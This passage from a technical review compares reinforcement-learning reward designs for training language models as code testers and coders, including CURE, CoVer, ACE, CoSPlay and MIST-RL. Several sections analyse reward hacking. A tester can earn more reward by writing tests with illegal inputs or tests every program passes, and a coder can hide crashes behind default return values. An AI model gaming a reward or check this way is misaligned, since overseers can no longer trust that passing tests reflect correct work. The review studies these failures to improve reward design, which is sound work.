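| Writing code only | 11.16 | 18.53 |
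| Both (TCS) | 12.31 | 20.63 |

Training only as a tester made the model somewhat better at writing programs, and training in both roles worked better than training only as a coder. Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit from teaching a coder to compare programs. With the same number of sampled answers per problem, their coder scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. These results suggest that judging programs can help a model learn to write them, even when its judgements do not affect the coding reward.

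Joint training also gave TCS a tester better suited to its own coder. On TACO, selecting among the TCS coder's programs with TCS's own tests gave a success rate of 20.52%, compared with 18.79% using tests from the model trained only to write tests.

Tests aimed at a coder's failures can also teach it to overcorrect. In the self-play experiments by Chauhan and colleagues, almost all the tasks that corrected "at most *n*" used lists containing *n*. The model learned to include *n*, but when *n* was missing from the list, it increasingly counted the next larger value too. After three rounds, it counted too many values in 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions. Nobody has measured this effect in the four tester loops. The same could happen to a coder if the tests covered only its past failures and left out similar cases it used to get right.

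### Do opposed rewards encourage bad tests?

As the coder improves, correct tests expose bugs in fewer of its programs, so the tester has more reason to try unusual inputs, whose correct outputs are often harder to predict. ATGEN gives weak evidence of this effect. As the limit on the search for harder programs rose from 10 attempts to 30, the share of inputs that exposed a fault rose from 47.96% to 49.94%, while the share of correct outputs fell from 74.09% to 70.69%. However, most of the fall in accuracy came between 20 and 30 attempts, when the supply of harder programs barely changed. Harder programs also do not always make a tester less accurate, since the adaptive tester was more accurate than the one trained on a fixed set, at 74.42% against 71.56%.

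Opposed rewards can also increase the tester's incentive to use illegal inputs as the coder improves. Suppose Code-A1's coder has learned to write E, which is correct, and the reference is A. Five different correct tests with legal inputs earn the tester 0.5, the most it can earn legitimately, because E passes them all. If the tester replaces one of them with T5, which expects None for an empty list (an illegal input), A passes T5 and E crashes. Validity stays at 1, difficulty rises from 0 to 0.2, and the reward rises to 0.6.

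The Mistake Book would then store T5. If T5 were the only stored test for the question, a later copy of E that passed every new test would earn the coder 0.5, while A would earn 1. Once the coder's programs reliably handled empty lists as A does, T5 would leave the Mistake Book and the tester would have an incentive to find another illegal input.

UTRL shares this weakness, since it can reward a suite for rejecting correct programs. ATGEN and stage 2 of TCS use only faulty programs as targets, so the tester can usually earn the reward legitimately.

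None of the four groups reports how often its tester wrote illegal inputs, or whether the rate rose as the coder improved. The coders' gains on separate benchmarks make it unlikely that bad tests dominated training, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Running a validator on tests saved from each stage of training would help settle the question.

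## Can a tester be rewarded without a correct solution?

ATGEN, TCS, UTRL and Code-A1 all need a reference solution to decide whether a generated test is correct. Many programming tasks come with tests but no verified solution. For these tasks, a method can still run sampled programs on the ground-truth tests, sort the programs into correct and faulty ones, and judge each new test by how it separates the two groups. This requires no reference solution, but someone must already have worked out the correct outputs for the existing tests.

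Wang and colleagues use this approach in CURE, the method from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester*. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each of about 4,500 contest tasks. A program counts as correct if it passes every ground-truth test for its task. The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes, so the model cannot raise this reward by writing easy tests for its own programs.

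### How CURE derives its reward

Wang and colleagues start from best-of-N selection and ask when a correct program will pass more generated tests than a faulty one. The answer depends on three probabilities:

- *p*_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- *p*_01 is the probability that the faulty program passes a correct test.
- *p*_00 is the probability that the faulty program passes a wrong test.

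They assume that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A test then puts the correct program one point ahead if the test is correct and the faulty program fails it, which happens with probability *p*_u(1 − *p*_01). It puts the faulty program one point ahead if the test is wrong and the faulty program happens to give the output it demands, which happens with probability (1 − *p*_u)*p*_00. In all other cases the two programs stay level. The correct program's average gain per test is therefore

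`μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00`

With enough independent tests, the correct program will almost certainly lead if μ is positive, and the faulty program will if μ is negative. The bound behind TCS subtracts the probability of any wrong test, whereas μ subtracts only the probability of wrong tests that favour the faulty program. Every program in the running example fails T3, so T3 does not lower μ directly.

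The theorem also shows that the lead becomes more reliable as tests are added, because the probability that the correct program is not ahead after *m* tests is at most exp(−μ²*m*/8). This bound is weak for the numbers CURE uses. With 16 tests and μ = 0.5, it only guarantees a probability below 61%. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, more loosely than necessary. Each test changes the lead by between −1 and 1, and for that range the usual form of the inequality gives exp(−μ²*m*/2), or about 14% in the same case.

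To reward a single test, CURE estimates the three probabilities from the sampled programs. It sets *p*_u to 1 if all the correct programs pass the test and to 0 otherwise, and it estimates *p*_01 and *p*_00 from the share of faulty programs that pass. Multiplying by the number of faulty programs, which is the same for every test of a task, gives a simple rule:

`if every correct program passes: reward = number of faulty programs that fail`

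`otherwise: reward = −(number of faulty programs that pass)`

The formula printed in the paper does not quite match this rule. It multiplies the positive part of the reward by a factor for every sampled program, and the factor for a faulty program is always 0, so one faulty program cancels that part. If there are no faulty programs, the formula multiplies the positive part by 0 anyway. Taken literally, it could never give a test more than 0. Wang and colleagues describe the rule correctly in words, so the product must be meant to include only the correct programs.

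| Test | A to E sampled | Only B, C and D sampled |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (trivial) | 0 | 0 |
| T2 (catches B and D) | 2 | 2 |
| T3 (wrong) | 0 | 3 |
| T4 (catches B, C and D) | 3 | 3 |
| T5 (illegal input) | 0 | 3 |

When the sample includes all five programs, CURE ranks the tests well. T5, the illegal empty list, earns no reward because the correct program E crashes on it. Correct samples thus serve as extra reference solutions that nobody has to collect. A wrong test scores lower than T3 if it agrees with a buggy program's output. For example, a test that expects 5 for [5,5,3] scores −2 because B and D return 5.

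A faulty program is labeled correct if the ground-truth tests miss its bug. Suppose the sample also contains F, which returns None whenever the second-largest value is 0, and the ground-truth tests never use a zero. F then counts as correct. T6 rightly expects 0 for [0,5], so F fails it, and T6 scores −2 because the faulty programs B and C pass it. If the ground-truth tests had included a zero, F would have counted as faulty and T6 would have scored +2.

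### When every sampled program is faulty

The last column of the table gives the scores when the coder writes only B, C and D. None of these programs is correct, so the condition "every correct program passes" holds automatically. If a product with no factors is counted as 1, as is standard in mathematics, the wrong test T3 ties with T4 for the top score of 3.

Counting the empty product as 0 would not help. Each of the five scores would drop by 3, to −3, −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the GRPO advantages would stay the same, at +0.69 for each of T3, T4 and T5. The tester's update would have to skip tasks without a correct solution or give all their tests the same reward. The paper's derivation does not cover this case.

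It is probably not rare for every sampled program to be faulty. In *ACE*, Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that CURE trains, ten attempts at each of its held-out CodeContests problems. The model solved 40.2% of them at least once, so all ten programs were faulty for about 60% of the problems. CURE samples 16 programs and its coder improves during training, so this share should be lower in CURE, but not zero.

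These tasks did not ruin CURE's training, however it handles them. The 7-billion-parameter model's test accuracy on CodeContests rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. When tests were rewarded only for being passed by all correct programs, *p*_00 was 14.7%, compared with 9.1% under the full reward. The negative scores therefore seem to discourage wrong tests that faulty code passes, as the theory intends.

Wang and colleagues changed the reward to favour short answers for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before it answers. If a test scores above average, its reward is the median length of all such answers minus the length of its own answer, before some rescaling. This gives a negative reward to any good test whose answer is longer than the median, although they intend good tests to keep positive rewards. The formula also ignores how far above average a test scored, so T2 and T4 would count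 equally if their answers were equally long. The model's answers shrank to 64.8% of their former length, and its test accuracy still rose on all five benchmarks.

They then trained a separate 14-billion-parameter coder using only this model's tests. After 150 steps, the coder had improved about as much as one trained on ground-truth tests. However, the tester itself had been trained using ground truth.

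### Rewarding information about correctness

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) also labels programs with ground-truth tests, but its method, CoVer, can reward a test that some correct programs fail. The reward is based on mutual information, which here is how much a test's verdict on a program reduces uncertainty, on average, about whether the program is correct. If half the programs are correct, a test that separates them perfectly provides one bit of information, and a test that every program passes provides none.

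Mutual information alone would also reward a test that good programs fail and bad ones pass, since its verdicts are just as revealing. CoVer therefore pays only if the covariance between verdicts and correctness is positive, meaning that better programs tend to pass more often:

`reward = I(verdicts; correctness) if their covariance is positive, otherwise 0`

The table shows the reward for tests A to E, treating each program as either right or wrong. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages when the five tests form one group.

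| Test | Programs that pass | CoVer reward (bits) | CoVer advantage | CURE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | all | 0 | −0.96 | −0.79 |
| T2 | A, C, E | 0.42 | +0.22 | +0.79 |
| T3 | none | 0 | −0.96 | −0.79 |
| T4 | A, E | 0.97 | +1.76 | +1.58 |
| T5 | A | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.79 |

CoVer rewards the illegal test, T5, because the only program that passes it is correct. T4 and T2 keep T5's advantage just below zero in this group, but it would be positive in a group where the only other tests were T1 and T3. The same tolerance reduces the effect of a wrong label. If F is mislabeled as correct, CoVer gives T6 a reward of 0, while CURE gives it −2.

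The actual method scores each program by the share of ground-truth tests it passes, rather than labeling it right or wrong. Nunez and Najafirad explain that hardly any program passes all the ground-truth tests early in training, so right-or-wrong labels would be the same for almost every program and no generated test could earn a reward.

This also changes the rewards when the sample contains only B, C and D. With T1, T2 and T4 as the ground-truth tests, C passes two of the three and B and D pass one each. T2 earns 0.92 bits because C passes it and the two worse programs fail. T3, the wrong test, now earns nothing even though the sample has no correct program. But T4 earns nothing either, because all three programs fail it.

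When there are few programs, the finer labels can reward a wrong test and give a correct one nothing. Suppose the sample is B, D and F, and the ground-truth tests are T1, T2, T4 and T6. F passes three of these tests, B two and D one. Only F, the best of the three programs, passes a wrong test that expects None for [0,5], and that test earns 0.92 bits. T6 has the same input and the right output, but only B passes it. B's label is exactly average, so the covariance is 0 and T6 earns nothing.

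In that sample every program has a different label, so a program's label reveals its verdict exactly. Mutual information is then as high as it can be for a test with that number of passes, no matter which programs pass, so only the covariance check can separate good tests from bad. This problem remains even though the labels take a fixed set of values, which Nunez and Najafirad argue makes a correction for small samples unnecessary.

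The paper's worked example shows the effect with 16 programs, eight of them correct. A test that passes all eight correct programs and one faulty one earns a reward of 0.685 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.99 bits. That is the most any test with nine passes and seven failures can earn. With right-or-wrong labels for the programs, the reward would have been only 0.72 bits, because one faulty program passed.

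### Repeated and permissive tests

CURE scores each test separately, so 16 copies of T4 would each earn the top score. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the different inputs in tests written by several models. The 14-billion-parameter CURE model wrote accurate tests but used relatively few different inputs, and *CoSPlay* suggests that reinforcement learning may have made its tests more accurate but less varied.

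CoVer tries to prevent this by sampling 32 tests per task and scoring only the 16 it ranks highest. It ranks lowest any tests that it cannot parse or that lack an input or output. Next lowest are tests that repeat another test's input, followed by tests that exactly the same programs pass as another test. For instance, a test that expects None for [9] would add nothing to T4. The filter does not check whether an input is legal.

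In one of the paper's examples, the 16 remaining tests are all different but still miss a fault. The program has to copy one list onto another. The faulty program instead makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. A test can expose this only by copying, then changing one list, then reading the other. None of the 16 tests does all three, so the faulty program passes them all, but it fails four of the eight ground-truth tests.

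Nunez and Najafirad call the drift towards easy tests "permissiveness collapse". They argue that if a test's reward depends only on which programs pass it, the simplest way to earn a high reward is to write a test that every program passes. The argument holds when the reward equals the pass rate, since T1 would then get 1 on A to E and T4 would get 0.4. CURE's full reward avoids the problem because it gives T1 nothing.

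They did not measure the collapse directly. In their ablations, they report only the trained 7-billion-parameter model's average score for writing programs across five benchmarks.

| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.18 |
| Coder only | 33.51 |
| Tester rewarded for passes | 33.91 |
| No removal of repeated tests | 34.27 |
| Right-or-wrong labels | 34.75 |
| Full CoVer | 35.94 |

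Training a tester with the reward for passes scored only 0.40 points higher than training the coder alone. A second run of the full method scored 35.33, 0.61 points below the first, so the 0.40-point gain may be due to chance. The result is consistent with the idea that permissive tests teach the model little, but it does not show that the tests became permissive. It is also unclear which reward was used, because the main text describes a reward of 1 when all correct programs pass, while the appendix describes the share of all programs that pass. The first reward at least gives T3 nothing because it fails A and E, while the second favours any test that most programs pass, whether or not those programs are correct.

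CoVer needs at least one ground-truth test per task. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without ground-truth tests to future work, and warn that it would have to deal with both permissive tests and mistakes that the coder and tester share.

### Using less outside truth

Lin, Shen and colleagues introduced Sol-Ver in 2025 as an earlier attempt to train one model as both coder and tester. According to Nunez and Najafirad, it selects tests by which branches of a program they exercise, and it trains the model first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Branch coverage can be measured without a correct solution, but it depends only on a test's input. T1 and T3 have the same input, so they exercise the same branches, even though one of them expects the wrong output.

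Nunez and Najafirad report that CoVer beats Sol-Ver by 31.4 points on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, but the two methods started from different models. Sol-Ver's published score with Llama 3.1 8B is 41.0%. In CoVer's evaluation, the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 49.97% before any CoVer training, so the evaluations are too different to compare the methods.

ACE avoids wrong expected outputs by having the tester write only an input. Huang and colleagues run each input on 16 programs and record which programs crash or fail to finish. An input counts as good if at least one program fails and at least one runs normally, and as bad if every program runs normally. They discard inputs on which every program fails, because these are often illegal. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples, then makes the good inputs more likely.

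ACE does not count a wrong answer as a failure, so it misses many faults. On [5,5,3], B and D return the wrong value without crashing, so ACE marks the input as bad. It also marks [0,5] as bad, although D and F get it wrong. It marks [7] as good because B, C and D crash, and the empty list as good because A returns None while the other four crash. Huang and colleagues say they discard inputs that break the specification, but they do not describe a validator that would find such inputs. In a sample of the trained tester's inputs, about 30% were boundary or extreme-value inputs, a category that includes empty inputs.

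Crashes are also easy to hide. A coder can make its program catch every error and return a default value, so that it runs without crashing on inputs such as [7] even if that value is wrong. Huang and colleagues name this risk but did not measure it.

Ground-truth tests limit the damage in ACE, which trains the coder to imitate only those of its own programs that pass at least 80% of these tests and run normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs. The loop as a whole therefore relies on known right answers, although Huang and colleagues write that execution outcomes alone are enough.

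ACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on CodeContests from 41.7% to 46.7%, but it is hard to tell how much the tester contributed. In the ablations, replacing the tester's inputs with random ones lowered the success rate from 34.8% to 30.7%. Leaving the tester untrained lowered it further, to 24.9%, and nothing in the method explains why an untrained tester would do worse than random inputs. The full method's 34.8% is also far below the 46.7% in the main results, though the model and benchmark seem to be the same. None of the ablations trains the coder on programs selected by ground-truth tests alone, and such training could account for much of the gain.

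### When code and tests share a mistake

The theorem behind CURE assumes that the tests are independent and that a faulty program passes every wrong test with the same probability. These assumptions are plausible if mistakes are random, since there are many possible wrong outputs and two mistakes will rarely match. They fail if the coder and tester misread the task in the same way.

Suppose that 70% of the generated tests are correct and that B, the wrong program that counts duplicates, passes 80% of those. If the other 30% contain scattered errors and B passes one in ten of them, the correct program's average lead over B per test is μ = 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11, so adding tests makes the correct program more likely to be chosen. If the tester also counts duplicates, and B passes all the wrong tests, μ is 0.14 − 0.3 = −0.16. The tests are still 70% correct, but adding more of them now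 makes B more likely to be chosen.

Chauhan and colleagues found complete agreement of this kind in their self-play experiments. The planted misreading of "at most *n*" reached the answer key for all 1,302 tasks that they could check in three rounds. They had planted it in the model's programs as well as its explanations, so the experiments show what happens once a mistake is in the code but don't measure how often natural mistakes get there.

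Natural mistakes were less uniform. The untrained model often rounded 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to the even number 54. On 60 tasks where this error was possible, the model's stated output was right 22 times, matched the rounding error 14 times and was wrong in some other way 24 times. About a third of the wrong outputs therefore shared one error, so the mistakes were far from independent but also far from identical.

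Using another model as a check helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Chauhan and colleagues used the original model to correct the answer key, but even that model sometimes made one of the planted mistakes on its own, counting "the *k*-th smallest" from zero. It did this on 5–8% of the relevant tasks in some runs and 26–34% in others. They connect this to a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

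A model can also write the mistake into the task. When Chauhan and colleagues asked for lists that did not contain the limit, the planted model kept the limit in the list and sometimes added that the limit did not count. The misread answer was then right for the new task, so any correct program would give the same answer.

Ground-truth tests partly protect CURE and CoVer during training by labeling B as faulty. CURE therefore lowers the score of any wrong test that B passes, even when the sample contains no correct program. CoVer's covariance check has a similar effect when B is worse than the other programs. Neither method has these labels when a user later uses the generated tests to choose a program.

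### Can programs and tests correct each other?

Two groups have tried to choose programs without a reference solution or ground-truth test suite. Their work shows how far agreement between programs and tests can be trusted, but it does not provide a reward for a tester because neither group trains the model.

In *BACE*, Silva and Perera (2026) start from the failure of AgentCoder, an earlier, simpler system in which a model writes tests and then repairs its program until the program passes them. With GPT-OSS-120b, AgentCoder solved 52.1% of 80 recent contest problems, while simply asking the model for a program solved 57.5%. Silva and Perera attribute the lower score to faulty tests, which led the model to replace valid solutions.

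They did not count how often this happened, and AgentCoder's score varied by several points between runs. But the results by difficulty level support their explanation. On easy problems, where the first program was nearly always right and a repair was more likely to break it than improve it, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 79.6%. On hard problems it hardly changed. With GPT-5-Mini, whose first programs were right less often, AgentCoder raised the success rate from 45.0% to 57.5%.

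BACE keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, and gives each program and test a probability of being correct. When a program passes a test, the test's probability rises if the program's own probability is above a threshold, about 5% with the published settings, and falls if it is below. The examples in the task description serve as fixed tests, called anchors, and the probability of any program that fails one drops to zero.

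Improving the programs using only the anchors solved 41.4% of the 37 hardest problems. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and improving the tests as well raised it to 49.6%. These figures are averages of three runs, and the spread between runs was four to eight points, so they suggest this order but do not establish it.

Silva and Perera argue that a wrong program is unlikely to mislead BACE, because it would have to pass both the anchors and the tests that other credible programs support. This holds for scattered mistakes, but programs that share a misreading can pass both whenever the anchors do not cover it. If the only example in the running task were [1,2,3], B would pass it, and so would a whole population of programs that count duplicates.

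CoSPlay, the method of Hu and colleagues, gives no special role to the examples. The model works out the output for each test input four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test if at least three answers agree. It then runs 16 programs on 16 tests and uses the number of passes on each side to decide what to change. On programs A to E and tests T1 to T5, the steps would work well:

1. CoSPlay replaces T5, because only one program passes it and the two may share a mistake.
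2. It asks the model to repair B and D, which fail T2, the most widely passed test that some program still fails.
3. It replaces T1 and T3 if they still do not separate the programs.

Now suppose the programs are one copy of A and fifteen copies of B, and the tester expects 5 for [5,5,3]. Fifteen of the sixteen programs pass this wrong test, so CoSPlay may choose it to guide repairs and tell the model to "fix" A, the only correct program. Asking for the output four times would not help if the model misreads the task each time. CoSPlay settles ties by choosing from the largest group of programs that give the same outputs, which here would be the copies of B.

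Hu and colleagues recognise a limit of this kind. They calculate that passing more of the generated tests indicates a better program only if the tests reach a certain accuracy, and they expect CoSPlay to fail when a model is too weak for the task. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, CoSPlay raised the best-of-16 success rate from 22.1% to 33.2%, slightly above the 32.9% of the 7-billion-parameter CURE model, which was trained on ground-truth tests. Shared mistakes were evidently not common enough on these benchmarks to outweigh the gains.

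A training reward based on the same agreement would be riskier. When CoSPlay chooses a wrong program, the model does not change, so the error does not affect the next task. Reinforcement learning would make the shared mistake more likely in both the programs and the tests, so they would agree even more often in the next round.

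## Is a mutation score a safer reward?

Most of the methods described so far take their faulty programs from a coder. Mutation testing makes them from a correct program instead. A tool creates copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` turned into `<=`. A test catches a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that its tests catch.

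The score is attractive as a reward because the change in each mutant is known, and a test that every mutant passes earns nothing. Mutants are also quick to make and test. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran the rule-based tool mutmut on the 164 short programs of the HumanEval benchmark, and it made and tested 2,841 mutants in under two hours. But many were of little use, because 1,063 did not compile or ran out of time, and the benchmark's own few tests caught another 1,473.

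A high mutation score also requires more than high coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a generated suite that executed every line and branch of a program but caught only 4% of its mutants. In another example, a mutant of a date-checking function changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` for months with 30 days, so the function rejects the first of the month. Only a test with day 1 catches this mutant, but language models usually tried day 0, which both versions reject, or day 2 and later, where both versions agree.

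### Five mutants of program A

The reference solution A sorts the list's distinct values into `s`, then returns `s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None`. The table shows the results of five mutants of A on the correct tests T1, T2, T4 and T6, and on T5, whose input is illegal.

| Mutant | Change | T1: [1,2,3] gives 2 | T2: [5,5,3] gives 3 | T4: [7] gives None | T5: [] gives None | T6: [0,5] gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
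| M1 | `-2` becomes `-1` | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| M2 | `set` is dropped | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| M3 | `> 1` becomes `>= 1` | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| M4 | `> 1` becomes `!= 1` | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| M5 | `> 1` becomes `>= 2` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

T1, T2 and T4 together catch three of the five mutants. T1 was trivial against programs B, C and D, but here it catches M1.

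As under the earlier rewards, the wrong test T3 earns nothing because the reference solution fails it. Without that check, T3 would seem to catch four of the five mutants, more than any other test, because only M1 returns T3's expected output of 3 for [1,2,3].

### How MIST-RL rewards a suite

In a pilot study for *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, generate 20 tests for each problem in HumanEval+. A quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for more than 85% of the suite's mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions checked parts of the program where earlier tests had already caught every mutant. Developers still have to run, read and maintain these redundant tests.

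MIST-RL gives CodeRM-8B further training with a reward that discourages redundant tests. The tester sees a task and its correct solution, and writes a suite. A tool mutates the solution using six groups of rules, which change arithmetic operators, comparisons, `and` and `or`, assignments such as `+=`, constants, and plus or minus signs. These rules would produce M1, M3 and M4 from A, but not M2 or M5. The computer then runs the tests in order, keeps a list of the mutants caught so far, and scores the test in position *t*:

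`original fails the test: reward = a fixed penalty`

`original passes, no new mutant caught: reward = −0.5 · e^(t/10)`

`original passes, new mutants caught: reward = 0.05 · quality + β · (new mutants, weighted)`

The penalty for a redundant test is 0.55 if it is the first test in the suite and 1.36 if it is the tenth, so padding is penalised more in a long suite than in a short one. The quality score is higher for assertions that require an exact value or a particular error than for those that only check whether something is true. The score is capped, so the tester cannot keep raising it by adding assertions to one test.

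The suite's reward is the sum of these rewards divided by the square root of the number of tests. The table uses β = 3, counts each mutant as 1, and omits the quality score.

| Suite, in order | Mutants caught | Sum | Sum divided by √length |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T4 | 3 | 9.00 | 5.20 |
| T2, T4 | 3 | 9.00 | 6.36 |
| T2, T4, T5 | 4 | 12.00 | 6.93 |
| T2, T4, T6 | 3 | 8.33 | 4.81 |

T1 adds nothing to the sum, because T2 also catches M1. Placed after T2, it would incur a penalty.

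Dividing by the square root can lower the reward when the model adds a useful test, which Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. If the first test catches three mutants and the second catches one more, the reward falls from 9 to 8.49. Since a few tests usually catch most of the mutants, a suite of one test would often score highest. The trained model writes about six tests, which fits better with the algorithm in the paper's appendix, which returns the plain sum.

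The paper also gives two values for β (3 and 1) and two for the penalty on a test that the original fails (−1 and −10). Suppose a test will catch one new mutant if its expected output is right. With β at 3 and a penalty of −1, writing the test raises the expected sum if the chance of being right is above 25%, which would encourage guessing. With β at 1 and a penalty of −10, the chance has to be above 91%, which would strongly discourage guessing.

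A suite that contains no tests, or that Python cannot parse, gets a reward of −100. One such suite can greatly shrink the differences in advantage between the other suites in a GRPO group. If seven suites score about 6 and the eighth scores −100, the standard deviation is about 35, so catching one more mutant raises a suite's advantage by less than 0.1.

### What the training achieved

On HumanEval+, MIST-RL caught far more mutants than the model it started from, and with fewer tests.

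| Model | Mutants caught | Pass on the source program | Tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST-RL | 74.03% | 74.86% | 6.14 |
| CodeRM-8B (before this training) | 45.53% | 70.61% | 7.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.69% | 74.31% | 5.12 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.18% | 40.99% | 2.33 |

The pass rate on the correct program rose by only about four points, and roughly a quarter of the output still rejected correct code. MIST-RL's gain over CodeRM-8B in mutants caught was much smaller on two other benchmarks, at 9.2 points on MBPP+ and 8.8 on DS-1000. When Zhu and colleagues used each model's tests to pick one of ten candidate programs, the success rate was 48.78% with MIST-RL and 45.73% with CodeRM-8B, a difference of five problems out of 164.

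The ablations support both main parts of the reward. When the tester earned credit for mutants that earlier tests had already caught, the mutation score fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high but the average suite grew from 6.14 to 14.20 tests.

*Ockhamareto* reports weaker results for a re-implementation of MIST-RL on Qwen3.5-4B. On 2,126 Python functions from real projects, the first five tests in each suite caught 31.3% of the mutants. The penalty did not keep the suites short either. All the baselines, including this re-implementation, averaged 12 to 16 tests per function. A plain reward for the suite's mutation score and correctness did worse, raising the share of mutants caught from 14.5% to 18.9%.

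Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every test in a suite the same advantage. *Ockhamareto* adjusts the advantage of each test's tokens separately. It takes the share of mutants that each test was the first to catch, subtracts the suite's average share and multiplies by 0.5. In the suite T2, T4, T6, the tests are first to catch two, one and none of the five mutants, so the adjustments are +0.1, 0 and −0.1. A suite also gets a bonus, but only if no other suite in its group has a better score or fewer tests without being worse on the other measure. The resulting tester caught 49.9% of the mutants with about three tests per function. Without the individual adjustments it caught 41.2%, and without the bonus 40.0%.

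Three tests is also about what a typical function needs. For 100 of the functions, the researchers pooled many generated suites and looked for the point after which more tests added little. The median was three, but the range was one to fourteen, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted how many tests it needed. A fixed target such as UTRL's twelve would be too high for most of these functions.

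The gain in mutants caught came with only a modest gain in correctness for the largest model.

| Model size | Mutants caught, before and after | Tests the reference passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.5%, 49.9% | 27.6%, 68.8% |
| 9 billion | 19.8%, 54.3% | 38.3%, 64.2% |
| 27 billion | 30.5%, 61.0% | 54.6%, 60.1% |

After training, the larger testers caught more mutants but wrote a larger share of wrong tests. Removing the adjustments for individual tests raised the 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct tests to 77.1%, even though those adjustments include a penalty for wrong tests. This may be because the adjustments push the model towards unusual inputs, whose outputs are harder to predict.

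### Mutants that no legitimate test can catch

M5 is an equivalent mutant: it behaves like the original on every input. A whole number is greater than 1 exactly when it is at least 2, so no test can distinguish M5 from A. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% of all mutants, and Kiele and colleagues cite 5% to 20%.

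Equivalent mutants make a suite look worse than it is, since even a perfect suite could not score 5/5 here. They do less harm in training. Every suite for A misses M5, so M5 mainly wastes computation and does not change which suites in a GRPO group score above the average.

M4 is more dangerous. It differs from A only on the empty list, where `len(s)` is 0, so it too is equivalent to A on legal inputs. The illegal test T5 catches it and raises the mutation score from 3/5 to 4/5. MIST-RL's reward for T2 and T4 also rises, from 6.36 to 6.93. Turning `>` into `!=`, as M4 does, is one of MIST-RL's standard rules, so the example is not contrived.

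Zhu and colleagues try to avoid equivalent mutants with simple checks, such as confirming that a changed constant differs from the old one. That check would not remove M4. They also describe a filter that keeps a mutant only if a simple preliminary test can catch it or if it makes the correct solution fail, though it is unclear how a mutant could make the correct solution fail. Taken literally, the filter would remove both equivalent mutants and the subtle ones the method is meant to target. Checking that each test input is legal would be a better remedy, since T5 would then earn no reward and M4 would become as harmless as M5.

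### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

On legal inputs, M3 behaves the same as program C, which crashes when the list has only one distinct value, so a simple rule can reproduce a mistake that a programmer might make. But none of the five mutants resembles F, which returns None whenever the second-largest value is 0. Of these tests, only T6 exposes F, but the only mutant it catches is M1, which T2 also catches. MIST-RL would therefore treat T6 as redundant and lower the suite's reward from 6.36 to 4.81. The reward thus favours the illegal T5 over a correct test that finds a real fault.

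Language models can plant more realistic faults. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, search 130,000 real bugs for ones in code similar to the program being mutated, and show these to the model as examples. In one case the model replaced a call that counts rows with one that counts columns, a plausible mistake that rules for changing operators and constants would not produce.

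They compared the mutants with 1,991 real Java bugs. To measure how similar a mutant is to a bug, they divided the number of tests that fail on both by the square root of the product of the numbers that fail on each. A score of 100% means that the same tests fail on both. Their mutants averaged 38.44%, compared with 25.61% for LLMut, an earlier method. For 92.61% of the bugs, tests that expose the bug also caught at least one mutant, compared with 57.86% for LLMut. But only about 55% of the mutants failed a test that exposes the real bug, hardly more than LLMut's 53%.

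A test suite can catch a mutant but miss the bug even when the mutant and the bug are fairly similar. Of the tests T1, T2, T4 and T6, M1 fails three and F fails one of those three, so their similarity is 1/√3, or 58%. A suite of only T1, T2 and T4 catches M1 but misses F. The researchers also warn that a high mutation score may only show that the mutants are easy to catch.

To find what a suite misses, Kiele and colleagues show a model the task, the solution and the existing tests, and ask for a mutant that passes those tests but fails on other valid inputs. F is such a mutant for T1, T2 and T4. A much larger set of hidden tests then checks whether the mutant is faulty. On HumanEval, 87.8% of the mutants by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the existing tests and failed a hidden one. When the model did not see the tests, the figure was 12.2%, and for mutmut it was 4.4%. The method depends on a capable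 model, since GPT 4.1 Mini reached only 31.7% even when it saw the tests.

One of the researchers reviewed the 65 Gemini mutants, from HumanEval and a second benchmark, that the hidden tests had also missed. Of these, 49 contained real faults, seven relied on unclear task descriptions, and nine were equivalent. Three of the equivalent mutants differed from the original only on inputs that the task rules out, as M4 does, so a tester rewarded for catching them would learn to write tests with illegal inputs.

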